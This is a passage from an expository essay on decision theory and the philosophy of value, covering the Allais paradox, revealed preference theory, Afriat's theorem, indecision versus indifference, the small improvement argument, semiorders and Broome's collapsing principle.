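$$u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.89\,u(100) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

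and subtracting $0.89\,u(100)$ from both sides gives

$$0.11\,u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

If D is better than C, then

$$0.10\,u(500) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(100) + 0.89\,u(0),$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(0)$ gives the opposite inequality. So the trouble is not that the person has an unusual taste for money or an unusual fear of losing it. Whatever numbers we put in for the three prizes, the two choices contradict each other.

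Savage gave the main reply. He had himself chosen A and D when Allais asked him, and he then set out the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

| Prize in millions of francs | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, A and B give the same prize, and so do C and D. If one of the first eleven comes up, A gives the same prizes as C, and B gives the same prizes as D. Someone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. Savage changed his mind accordingly and concluded that he had made a mistake.

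Von Neumann and Morgenstern similarly reasoned that the alternative prizes in any gamble can't complement each other the way bread and wine can at a meal, because a person never receives two of them together.

Allais's prudent chooser could answer that the prizes do affect one another, because she chooses before she knows which ticket will come up. With A she is certain to be rich. With B, ticket 1 would leave her with nothing when she could have had a fortune, whereas with D she would probably have got nothing anyway. A defender of independence can count the regret as part of the prize, so that "nothing" and "nothing after turning down a fortune" are different outcomes. Her choices are then consistent with the axiom, but if we may redescribe outcomes whenever someone violates it, the axiom no longer rules out any choices.

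Mongin argues that Allais meant the example as an argument about what a rational person may do, and that later economists turned it into a test of what people actually do. In the main experiments of the 1960s and 1970s, between 27% and 61% of subjects violated expected utility, most of them by choosing as Allais predicted. The violations could also come from people failing to treat a two-stage gamble like the equivalent single-stage one, so these experiments do not show that independence alone is at fault.

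More recent evidence makes the pattern look less regular. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, examined 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It was more likely to appear when the prizes were large and hypothetical, and when each gamble was presented as a list of probabilities instead of in stages. The effect of presentation fits Savage's reply, since people may see the common part of two gambles more easily when it is shown as a separate stage.

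It is also unclear whether people accept Savage's reasoning once they have seen it. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people the argument against whichever choice they had made, and most often people still violated the axiom. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reported in 2022 that 83% of their subjects wanted their choices to follow Savage's version of independence, but three-quarters of these people then violated it. When shown the conflict, 34% of the violators changed their choices and 16% gave up the rule.

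Even if Allais was right, his example doesn't count against describing preferences with a single number. The person who chooses A and D may still have a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of gambles, in which case Debreu's theorem gives each gamble an index. That index isn't the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. Several later theories of choice, including prospect theory, also assign each gamble one number but calculate it differently.

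### Adding scores for pay and free time

So far each career has been a single outcome. People more often compare careers on several attributes, such as pay and free time, and would like to score each attribute and add up the scores. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) gives the standard account of when this is justified, and it founded much of multi-attribute utility theory.

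The test uses two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings high pay and plenty of free time, and tails brings low pay and little free time. In the second, heads brings high pay and little free time, and tails brings low pay and plenty of free time. Both tosses give the same chances of high pay and of plenty of free time. If utility is the sum of a score for pay and a score for free time, the two tosses must therefore have the same expected utility. So we can add the scores only if the person is indifferent between such tosses at every level of pay and free time. Someone who thinks money is useless without the leisure to spend it will prefer the first toss, while someone who mainly wants to avoid getting both low pay and little free time will prefer the second.

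The same test distinguishes between the three indices for $x$ loaves and $y$ bottles that were equally valid under Pareto's theory. For example, a person can be offered a choice between a coin toss that yields (4, 4) or (1, 1) and one that yields (4, 1) or (1, 4).

| Index | (4, 4) or (1, 1) | (4, 1) or (1, 4) | Preferred toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $xy$ | 8.5 | 4 | first |
| $\ln x + \ln y$ | 1.39 | 1.39 | neither |
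| $-1/(xy)$ | −0.53 | −0.25 | second |

All three rank bundles identically, but they describe people who would choose differently between gambles. A person's ranking of bundles therefore gives us no reason to require a sum, but indifference between all such tosses does.

When the test fails, a simple sum gives the wrong answers. Provided that her attitude to gambles on pay doesn't depend on how much free time she has, and the reverse, Keeney and Raiffa's method adds one more term. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be her scores for pay and free time, each running from 0 at the worst level on offer to 1 at the best. Then

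$$U = w_1s_1 + w_2s_2 + (1 - w_1 - w_2)\,s_1s_2.$$

If the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ add up to 1, the last term disappears and we are back to a sum.

We can measure the weights in the same way as the utility of M. A job with the best pay and the least free time has $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0$, so its utility is $w_1$. To find $w_1$, we offer her a choice between that job and a gamble that gives either the best of both or the worst of both. The probability of the best at which she is indifferent is $w_1$. Analysts often use an easier method called swing weighting. They ask her to imagine a job that is worst on both attributes, to say which one she would first raise to its best level, and then to judge how much raising the other would be worth compared with the first.

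Suppose she has three offers, and another hour of free time a week is always worth \$1,000 of yearly pay to her. Across the offers, pay varies by \$40,000 and free time by 20 hours a week, which are worth \$20,000 to her. The difference in pay is worth twice as much to her as the difference in free time, so pay gets a weight of 2/3 and free time 1/3.

| Job | Pay | Free hours a week | Pay score | Time score | Total |
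|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | \$90,000 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| School | \$70,000 | 36 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Orchestra | \$50,000 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

Suppose the school withdraws its offer and the law firm cuts its own to \$60,000. Pay now varies by only \$10,000, while free time still varies by 20 hours. The correct weights become 1/3 for pay and 2/3 for free time, and the orchestra wins by 0.67 to 0.33. Her preferences haven't changed, since an hour is still worth \$1,000 to her. With the old weights, the law firm would still score 0.67 after a pay cut of \$30,000, because \$60,000 is now the best pay on offer and scores 1.

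A weight of 2/3 on pay therefore means that the difference between \$50,000 and \$90,000 matters twice as much to her as the difference between 20 hours and 40, not that money in general matters twice as much as leisure. People tend to miss this when asked directly how important each attribute is. In two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, the weights people gave in answer to such questions did not change with the range.

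The weights also can't settle a comparison that the person herself can't make. Suppose she can say only that an hour is worth somewhere between \$500 and \$3,000. In the original offers, the 20-hour range in free time is then worth between \$10,000 and \$60,000, against \$40,000 for the range in pay. The weight on pay could be anything from 0.8 down to 0.4, and the law firm scores higher at 0.8 but the school scores higher at 0.4. An analyst who picks \$1,000 can give each job a total, but the resulting preference for the law firm is partly the analyst's own.

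## Revealed preference: what observed choices do and do not imply

The person with three job offers will eventually take one, even if she can't say what an hour of free time is worth to her. Economists can use this fact to build a strong reply to the philosophers. People who say they cannot compare law with music still become lawyers or musicians, and each such choice ranks one career above another. In principle, we could offer someone every pair of careers and record which one she takes. She has to take one, so every pair gets a ranking and her preferences are complete. If her choices also never form a cycle, we can number the careers so that she always takes the one with the higher number, and those numbers are a utility function. A philosopher who still insists that two of the careers are neither ranked nor tied seems to be describing a difference that has no effect on anything the chooser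 does.

### Samuelson's weak axiom

The economist Paul Samuelson began the research behind this reply in 1938. Pareto's followers still started from a ranking in the shopper's head, which nobody can observe. Samuelson proposed to start instead from what people buy and at what prices. He wanted to free the theory of demand "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Isaac's lecture notes).

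If a shopper buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, economists say her purchase reveals a preference for the first over the second. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference is that no two of her purchases reveal opposite preferences.

Suppose bread costs 1 franc a loaf and wine costs 2 francs a bottle, and a shopper buys one loaf and four bottles for 9 francs. She could have bought four loaves and one bottle for 6 francs, so her choice reveals a preference for the first bundle over the second. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys four loaves and one bottle for 9 francs when one loaf and four bottles would have cost 6. This reveals the opposite preference, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference.

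Indifference between the two bundles can't explain the reversal. In the first week she could have bought (4, 1) and had 3 francs left, enough for another loaf and another bottle. If she were indifferent, and if more is always better, she would have preferred (5, 2) to what she bought.

### Longer circles

The weak axiom applies only to pairs of purchases, so with three or more goods it does not guarantee a utility function. Suppose the shop also sells cheese, and over three weeks she chooses among three bundles of bread, wine and cheese: A = (1, 2, 0), B = (0, 1, 2) and C = (2, 0, 1).

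| Week | Prices of bread, wine, cheese | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | A |
| 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | B |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | C |

A shopper buys bundles A, B and C in successive weeks, spending 4 francs each time. Each week, one of the other two bundles costs 3 francs and she cannot afford the other. Her choices reveal a preference for A over B, then B over C, then C over A. Any two of these choices are consistent with each other, but no utility function can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

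Volterra had raised a similar difficulty against Pareto. Hendrik Houthakker dealt with it in 1950 by proposing the strong axiom, which rules out circles of any length. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), this showed that Samuelson's approach and ordinal utility theory have the same implications for demand. Samuelson had written in 1938 that he could not see that the missing part was "really an important problem", but after Houthakker's proof he said that he had always wanted a theory with all the observable consequences of ordinal utility. Samuelson had set out to remove utility from economics, but his approach became a method for deriving utility functions from choices.

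A shopper who satisfies only the weak axiom may still choose systematically. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano, 2022) shows that her choices can be represented by several utility functions instead of one, as if she were combining several partial sets of preferences.

### Afriat's theorem

Houthakker assumed that we know what a shopper would buy at every possible price and income. In 1967 Sydney Afriat found a test that needs only a finite number of purchases, which is what economists' records actually contain. Suppose that on occasion $t$ the shopper faces the prices $p_t$ and buys the bundle $x_t$, and write $p_t x$ for the cost of a bundle $x$ at those prices. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) gives a version of Afriat's theorem in which the following conditions are equivalent.

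1. Some utility function fits the record. That is, each $x_t$ scores at least as high as every bundle she could have afforded on that occasion, and near every bundle there is another that scores higher.
2. The record contains no circle, apart from circles made up entirely of ties. If a chain of revealed preferences leads from $x_t$ to $x_s$, then $x_t$ was not cheaper than $x_s$ on the occasion when she bought $x_s$.
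3. For each occasion there are a number $U_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ such that, for every pair of occasions,
$$U_s - U_t \le \lambda_t\,(p_t x_s - p_t x_t).$$
4. A continuous and concave utility function that increases with the amount of each good fits the record.

Without the second half of condition 1, a function that gave every bundle the same score would fit any purchases. In condition 3, $U_t$ is the utility of what she bought and $\lambda_t$ is the utility one more franc would have added. If each extra franc adds no more than the one before, a bundle that costs 2 francs more than her purchase can be better by at most $2\lambda_t$.

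The shopper who broke the weak axiom fails this test. In each week, the other week's bundle cost 3 francs less than the one she bought. Condition 3 therefore requires $U_2 - U_1 \le -3\lambda_1$ and $U_1 - U_2 \le -3\lambda_2$, so each bundle would need a lower utility than the other.

Afriat later proposed an efficiency index to measure how badly a record fails. To calculate it, we count a purchase as revealing a preference only over bundles that cost at most some fraction $e$ of what she spent. With $e = 0.9$, each of her 9-franc purchases still reveals a preference over any bundle that cost up to 8.10 francs, so the contradiction remains. At $e = 2/3$ the limit falls to 6 francs, exactly what the other bundle cost each week, and the theorem allows such ties. Any larger fraction brings the contradiction back, so the index is 2/3. Economists usually take this to mean that she may have wasted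 up to a third of her money. A consistent record scores 1, and experimenters use the index to grade people's choices in the laboratory.

Now suppose that she had bought (5, 2) in the first week and (2, 5) in the second, again for 9 francs each time. In either week the other bundle would have cost 12, which was more than she spent, so her purchases cannot conflict. Afriat's proof shows how to construct a utility function for $x$ loaves and $y$ bottles, and one result is

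$$u(x, y) = \min(x + 2y,\; 2x + y),$$

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. In the first week, $x + 2y$ was the price of a bundle, so no bundle for 9 francs or less could score above 9, and (5, 2) scores exactly 9. The same reasoning works for (2, 5) in the second week. But this function is not the only one that fits.

| Utility function | (5, 2) | (2, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| $\min(x + 2y,\; 2x + y)$ | 9 | 9 |
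| $\min(x + 2y + 1,\; 2x + y)$ | 10 | 9 |
| $\min(x + 2y,\; 2x + y + 1)$ | 9 | 10 |

If the first function describes her, she is indifferent between the two bundles. If the second does, she prefers (5, 2), and if the third does, she prefers (2, 5). Her purchases give us no reason to favour any of the three functions, and they don't show that she has any view on the matter. Someone who has an opinion only when one bundle contains at least as much of both goods could have bought the same things. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that the usual framework of revealed preference assumes completeness from the start, which rules out options that are neither ranked nor tied. A good fit therefore can't be evidence that no such options exist.

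### A circle of careers

Suppose the person in Raz's example thinks L+ is better than L but finds the musical career, M, incommensurate with both. When we offer her the careers in pairs, she picks L over M, M over L+, and L+ over L. These choices form a cycle, so no utility function fits them.

Yet her judgements don't contradict one another. Only in her last pick did she judge one career better. In the other two cases she thought neither was better but had to choose. Danan, in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, notes that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly only if we assume the preferences are complete.

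If she always takes L+ over L, her other two picks can fall in four ways.

| L or M | M or L+ | Utilities that fit |
|---|---|---|
| L | L+ | M = 1, L = 2, L+ = 3 |
| M | M | L = 1, L+ = 2, M = 3 |
| M | L+ | L = 1, M = 2, L+ = 3 |
| L | M | none |

If she tosses a fair coin for each of these two picks, a utility function will fit three times out of four, and an economist who sees only the picks will then find nothing unusual. The third row is the most misleading, because its numbers place music above law but below law with slightly better pay, a judgement she never made.

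An economist could ask her to choose again and again. If she tosses a coin each time, a circle will almost certainly turn up eventually. If instead she abides by a single toss, as in the earlier version of the example, it never will. A circle doesn't prove that she finds the careers incommensurate, either, since she may have changed her mind or made a mistake. (Whether someone could exploit her through a series of trades is a separate question, about what is rational.)

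### Sen on maximal and best options

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen explains how such a person can choose sensibly. An option is maximal if no available alternative is better than it. It is best, or "optimal", if it is at least as good as every alternative. When all three careers are on offer, M and L+ are both maximal, but neither is best because neither is at least as good as the other. L is not maximal, since L+ is better. She picked a maximal option from each pair in the circle, so she followed the same reasonable rule throughout.

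One reason to accept this rule is that people may have to choose before they have finished judging, as Sen (1997) observes in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it cannot tell which is better, would be better off eating either one. Its choice would then show that it preferred hay to starving, but not that it preferred one haystack to the other.

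Further thought doesn't always complete a person's ranking of the options. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) imagines a man, Ashraf, who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Sen thinks Ashraf may reason as far as anyone could and still not find one attack worse or the two equally bad. He would still have good reason to allow either attack rather than the destruction of all of Iraq. Sen calls a gap in a ranking "assertive" if it remains when the reasoning is complete, and "tentative" if more information or reflection might close it. Ashraf has to choose whichever kind of gap he faces, and we could not tell from his choice which kind it was.

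The same distinction applies to the shopper who broke the weak axiom. Suppose she ranks bundles only when one contains at least as much of both goods. She spent all 9 francs each week, so she could not have had more of one good without giving up some of the other. Both purchases were therefore maximal. The claim that she wasted up to a third of her money assumes that, by buying (4, 1) in the second week, she showed it was at least as good for her as (1, 4), but she showed only that she thought nothing she could afford was better.

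### Telling indecision from indifference

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choices can distinguish indecision from indifference. Economists might otherwise say that the two look the same from outside, so we may as well count L and M as tied. But if someone is indifferent between L and M, she should treat them alike in comparison with every third option. So if she prefers L+ to L, she should also prefer L+ to M, and never choose M when L+ is available. If she sometimes chooses M over L+, but never chooses L over L+, she is not indifferent between L and M.

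To apply this test, we need to know every option a person is willing to choose from a menu. One way to find out is to watch her choose from it many times. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, describe a person whose choices have this structure. Here is their example, applied to the careers.

| Menu | Chosen half the time each | Always chosen |
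|---|---|---|
| L, M | L and M | |
| M, L+ | M and L+ | |
| L, L+ | | L+ |
| L, M, L+ | M and L+ | |

These choices violate a version of the weak axiom for repeated choices, which says that someone willing to take L when M is available must also be willing to take L from any menu from which she would take M. This person is willing to take L when M is available and to take M from the full menu, but she never takes L from the full menu. Eliaz and Ok replace the axiom with a weaker one. It requires her to be willing to take L from a menu only if, for every option she would take from that menu, she is sometimes willing to take L when that option is available. The full menu doesn't meet this condition, because she would take L+ from it and she never takes L when L+ is available. Her choices are therefore consistent with the weaker axiom. An incomplete ranking that puts L+ above L and leaves M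 unranked against both explains the whole table.

The test works only with a suitable third option. If the only careers on offer are L and M, and she sometimes takes each, her choices don't show whether she is indifferent or undecided. Eliaz and Ok's definition then counts her as indifferent, because there is no third option to reveal a difference in how she treats L and M. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that this definition does not further restrict which choices an incomplete ranking can explain. The definition is partly a convention for describing choices, and choices alone cannot confirm it.

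People can also vary their choices because they make mistakes, their tastes change or they want to try something new, as Ok and Tserenjigmid note. Someone who chooses one option over another 99 times out of 100 passes their formal test for indifference, but they think it more plausible that she prefers the first option and occasionally makes a mistake. They therefore treat passing the test as necessary for indifference but not sufficient. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) studies how to distinguish preference, indifference and indecision in the laboratory. This is harder to do outside the laboratory because, for example, most people choose a career only a few times, and seldom from the same options.

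Even so, Eliaz and Ok's result undermines the opening reply. The distinction philosophers draw between being undecided and finding two options tied can affect what people do, and economists miss it when they record one choice from each pair and count every choice as a preference.

### Choices and beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Hausman raises a different objection, which applies even to people with complete preferences. People choose based on what they believe about their options. Beck retells an example in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because he thinks it is avocado cream. If we inferred that he prefers wasabi to going without, we would predict his later choices badly. Similarly, someone who would rather be a clarinettist may choose law because she wrongly believes the only orchestra in town is about to close. If she learned the truth, she would choose music, even though her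 preferences had not changed.

Her choice is therefore evidence about her preferences only if we also assume something about her beliefs. If we can attribute any beliefs to her, we can reconcile her choice of law with almost any ranking of the two careers. Models of consumer choice avoid this problem by assuming that buyers know everything relevant about the goods. That assumption is often close enough to true for bread and wine, but nobody knows how either career will turn out.

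Hausman (2000) concludes in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thinks its defenders rightly wanted economic theories to be testable but wrongly concluded that theories must not mention states of mind. His objection makes it harder to exclude evidence that preferences are incomplete, though it doesn't show that they are. An economist who wants to interpret the person's choice of a law career will probably have to ask her what she believed about the orchestra. It would be odd to trust her answer but ignore her when she adds that she finds neither career better and doesn't think them equally good.

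### Utility as a summary of behaviour

Some defenders answer that preferences in economics have always been facts about what people would choose, not states of mind. Someone prefers law to music, in this sense, if she would choose law in certain circumstances in which music was available, and her utility function summarizes such facts. Beck cites Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer as the best-known economists to hold this view, and several philosophers have recently defended it. One of them, Johanna Thoma, points out that this view lets economists apply the same theory to people who decide in very different ways, without waiting for psychologists to agree about how decisions work.

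Critics reply that such preferences cannot explain anything. If a preference for falafel is just a pattern of choosing falafel, saying that someone chose falafel because she preferred it is empty. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, hold that preferences and beliefs, like electrons, are real even though nobody observes them directly. Beck adds that economists can have the advantages Thoma describes if they define a preference as whatever inner state plays a certain causal role, since this definition also leaves the details to psychologists.

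Treating utility as a summary of past choices is coherent, and sometimes a summary is all an economist needs. But economists often also use utilities estimated from observed choices to predict choices they have not seen. Suppose the career chooser's picks happened to match the third row of the earlier table, with M at 2 and L at 1. The numbers fit those picks perfectly, but they also imply that she will take M over L next time. If she is tossing a coin, that prediction will be wrong half the time.

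Defenders can make the summary fit even a circle by describing the options more finely. Thoma considers someone who drinks coffee one day and tea the next, when she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. Her choices are consistent if "tea before an important meeting" counts as a separate option. Similarly, we could count L when the alternative is M as a different option from L when the alternative is L+. The circle then disappears, because no option appears in more than one choice. But as with regret in Allais's gambles, the freedom to redescribe options lets the theory fit any choices, so we learn nothing about the person from a good fit.

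On the summary view, these numbers also don't settle any question about value. If "M has more utility than L" means only that the person chooses M over L, a philosopher who thinks neither career is better can consistently accept it. The opening reply depended on treating each choice as a ranking of the careers themselves, which the summary view doesn't do. The numbers also can't guide a person who is still deciding, because which career has the higher utility depends on which one she chooses.

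To draw conclusions about what is good for people, economists therefore need a further assumption about which choices count. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious one, which Ok and Tserenjigmid compare with their own approach. Under this assumption, one option ranks strictly above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If someone sometimes chooses law over music and sometimes music over law, but never chooses the worse-paid legal career (L) when the better-paid one (L+) is available, then L+ ranks above L, and music (M) is unranked against both.

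## The small improvement argument and the replies to it

Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves M unranked against both L and L+ based on a person's choices. Philosophers reach the same result by judging the careers themselves, in an argument with three premises.

1. L is not better than M, and M is not better than L.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than M.

The conclusion is that L and M are not equally good, so given the first premise, they are incommensurate. Chang named this the small improvement argument. The improvement has to be small because if L+ paid an extra ten million dollars a year, many people would think it better than M and reject the third premise.

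### Why L and M cannot be tied

Suppose that L and M were equally good. Then L would be at least as good as M. L+ is at least as good as L, so by transitivity L+ is at least as good as M. L+ isn't better than M, so the two must be equally good, and so M is at least as good as L+. But L is at least as good as M, so by transitivity L is at least as good as L+, which contradicts the second premise.

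We can also check directly that no utility function fits all three premises. Under the second premise, L+ has a higher number than L, so M's number can fall in five places relative to theirs.

| M's number | False premises |
|---|---|
| below L | 1 and 3 |
| equal to L | 3 |
| between L and L+ | 1 and 3 |
| equal to L+ | 1 |
| above L+ | 1 |

The three premises are consistent only if we give up completeness and leave M unranked.

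Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue that "better than" is not transitive. If they are right, the small improvement argument fails, but this doesn't help anyone who wants to describe value with one number, because a utility function also requires transitivity.

### From preferences to values

An older argument for gaps points to options that are good in different ways. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes described three sets of experiments, each meant to support a different generalisation. One set was the largest, another varied the conditions most carefully, and the third supported the widest generalisation. Keynes thought that none of the three generalisations was more probable than another, but that they were not equally probable either. A critic can reply that they are tied, but the small improvement argument blocks this because any improvement to one side should break a tie.

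The argument was originally about preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) instead traces the argument to Ronald de Sousa, who used it in 1974 against the completeness axiom of expected utility theory.

In the 1980s, Derek Parfit, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Raz applied the argument to value. Parfit imagined a novelist and two poets competing for a literary prize, with the second poet slightly better than the first. Neither the novelist nor the first poet is worse than the other, but the second poet need not be better than the novelist. Raz turned this pattern into a test, counting two options as incomparable if neither is better and something could be better than one of them without being better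 than the other. Chang accepts the pattern but thinks it shows that the options are on a par.

### Perhaps one career is better and nobody can tell

Someone who lifts two heavy suitcases and can't tell which is heavier still won't be able to tell if we add a pair of socks to one of them. It would be a mistake to conclude that the suitcases differ in weight but neither is heavier. Defenders of complete comparability can say the same about careers. The person in Raz's example knows only that she can't tell which career is better, so she isn't entitled to the first premise, that neither is better.

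This explains many hard choices well, since people usually know little about how a career will turn out. It is less convincing when the relevant facts are known. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, a 2022 collection of essays, observe that further study and expert advice would not settle whether music is a higher art than sculpture. Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, finds the same pattern in a minor choice, between a lemon tart and an éclair at a favourite pastry shop. If someone has eaten both many times, it is hard to see what relevant fact she could be missing. A defender has to say that one of them is better for her even though she may never find out which.

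Tenenbaum has another explanation. Suppose someone wants to see a film and to eat out, but has time for only one. Her aim of seeing a film gives her a reason to prefer a good print to a scratched one, but it doesn't rank films against dinners, so a slightly better print doesn't settle what to do. On this account, she hasn't overlooked anything.

Ignorance also doesn't explain why she remains undecided about what to do. Suppose that she values L at 50 and thinks M is equally likely to be worth 40 or 60. The expected value of M is also 50, so she has no reason to favour either. If L+ is worth 51, she still doesn't know whether it is better than M, but it has the higher expected value and she should take it. With ordinary uncertainty, then, a small improvement to one of two evenly balanced options should settle the choice. If the extra pay leaves her just as torn, either she isn't guided by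 expected value or her uncertainty is too imprecise to give M an expected value.

If the ignorance reply is correct, every career has a place in a single ranking, and a utility function can represent how good each one is. But nobody knows what number the function assigns to M, not even the person whose career it would be.

### Luce's cups of coffee

Luce had also suggested a way to keep the number without assuming that indifference is transitive. In "Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination" (1956), he imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. We prepare 401 cups, increasing the sugar from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. He can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so he is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, he would be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but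 he prefers the first.

Luce's solution was to add a threshold. Each option has a number $u$, and a person prefers A to B only if the difference is large enough to notice:

$$u(A) > u(B) + t.$$

Suppose a person prefers one option to another only if its utility is higher by more than a threshold $t$, and is otherwise indifferent. Luce called rankings of this kind semiorders. They allow the pattern in Raz's example. If the threshold is 1 and the utilities are L = 0, M = 0.8 and L+ = 1.5, the person prefers L+ to L but is indifferent between M and either of them.

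The threshold works for these three careers but fails when we add a fourth. Let M+ be the musical career with slightly better pay, so that M+ is noticeably better than M. Many people who can't rank L+ against M also can't rank M+ against L, which the threshold doesn't allow. If M's number is at least as high as L's, then M+ exceeds L by more than the threshold, because it exceeds M by that much. If L's number is higher, then L+ exceeds M by more than the threshold for the same reason. Either way, people should be able to rank at least one of the two pairs.

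The other extension raises the lawyer's pay again. If L+ is noticeably better than L, and L++ is noticeably better than L+, then L++ is more than two thresholds above L, so M can't be within one threshold of both L and L++. A semiorder therefore allows the comparison to stay unsettled after one noticeable improvement, but not after two in a row. No single threshold describes someone who readily prefers an extra \$1,000 in either career but would need the lawyer's salary to rise by \$40,000 before she thought law better than music.

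We could let the threshold vary, since two legal careers are easier to compare than a legal and a musical one. With a threshold of 1 within a profession and 40 between professions, the numbers fit her judgements again. But M's number could now be almost anything within 40 of L's, so we can learn very little about it from her judgements. By contrast, an experimenter can estimate the numbers for the coffee quite closely, because two cups that taste the same may compare differently with a third.

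Luce's theory is also about which differences people can notice, and that may not be the difficulty here, since people can easily see how law differs from music. If one career is better by an amount too small to detect, the explanation is again that the chooser doesn't know which is better.

### Broome and vague comparisons

Broome thinks the problem comes from the word "better". His essay in Andersson and Herlitz's collection discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who, in occupied France, had to choose between looking after his mother and leaving to join the Free French in Britain. Broome keeps the first option fixed and varies the second, from a safe journey and useful service in the war to a dangerous journey that would probably fail. Leaving is definitely better at one end and definitely worse at the other. In the middle, neither option is definitely better.

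We can arrange the careers the same way, keeping M fixed and lining up legal careers that differ only in pay, from a pittance to a fortune. If the incommensurateness is what Broome calls soft, the careers in the middle are borderline cases of "better than M", just as a man with thinning hair is a borderline case of "bald". If it is hard, at least some of them are definitely neither better than M, nor worse, nor equally good. Broome argues that all incommensurateness in value is soft.

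He analyses vagueness using supervaluation, which holds that a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, or sharpenings, and that a sentence is definitely true if it is true on all of them. One sharpening of "better career" might give great weight to pay and rank L+ first, then L, then M. Another might give more weight to artistic fulfilment and rank M first, then L+, then L. On every sharpening, L is better, M is better or they are equally good. It is therefore definitely true that one of the three holds, although none of them is definitely true.

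The small improvement argument then fails, because each sharpening puts M in one of the five places in the table, and in each place at least one premise is false. The first premise is true only on a sharpening that makes L and M exactly equal, and on that sharpening L+ is better than M. The first premise is appealing because it resembles a true claim, that neither career is *definitely* better. Ryan Wasserman, Justin Klocksiem and Johan Gustafsson have objected that the argument doesn't rule out this kind of indeterminacy.

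### The collapsing principle

So far, vagueness is only a possible explanation. In the 1990s Broome tried to show that it rules out the alternatives, using what he called the collapsing principle. Applied to "better", the principle is that if it is definitely false that X is better than Y, but not definitely false that Y is better than X, then it is definitely true that Y is better than X. The idea is that any such asymmetry gives Y an advantage over X, and even the slightest advantage should make Y better.

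Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that some legal career H is hard incommensurate with M.

1. "Better than M" is vague, so some better-paid career K is a borderline case of it.
2. M is definitely not better than H, and K is better than H. So M is definitely not better than K, or by transitivity it would be better than H as well.
3. K is a borderline case, so it is not definitely not better than M.
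4. By the collapsing principle, K is definitely better than M.
5. But then K is not a borderline case after all.

So if "better" is vague at all, nothing is hard incommensurate. Almost everyone accepts that "better" is vague, so nearly all the criticism has been about the principle.

The principle seems to fail even in simple cases. Suppose two jobs are identical except that one comes with a company car, and it is indefinite whether a car counts towards how good a job is as a career. The job without the car is definitely not better. The job with the car might be better, so the principle implies that it definitely is. But it is better only if the car counts, and that is indefinite.

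Erik Carlson questioned the principle in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004). The counterexample that persuaded Broome came from Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*. In it, Elson prefers any large country to any country that isn't large as a holiday destination, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France may be better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, so France must be definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large. The principle therefore leads to a contradiction just because a borderline case exists.

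Gustafsson disputed Elson's step from "definitely better than Ireland" to "definitely large", though he offered a counterexample of his own. Broome defends the step. If France were only borderline large, there would be a sharpening on which it was not large and so was no better than Ireland. France therefore couldn't be definitely better than Ireland.

Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample to the principle that doesn't involve preferences. Sculptors are soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is not yet definite whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze, without the crown, is definitely not heavier than the statue, but the statue might be heavier than the original bronze, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The statue would then have to include only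 some of the crown, which is false.

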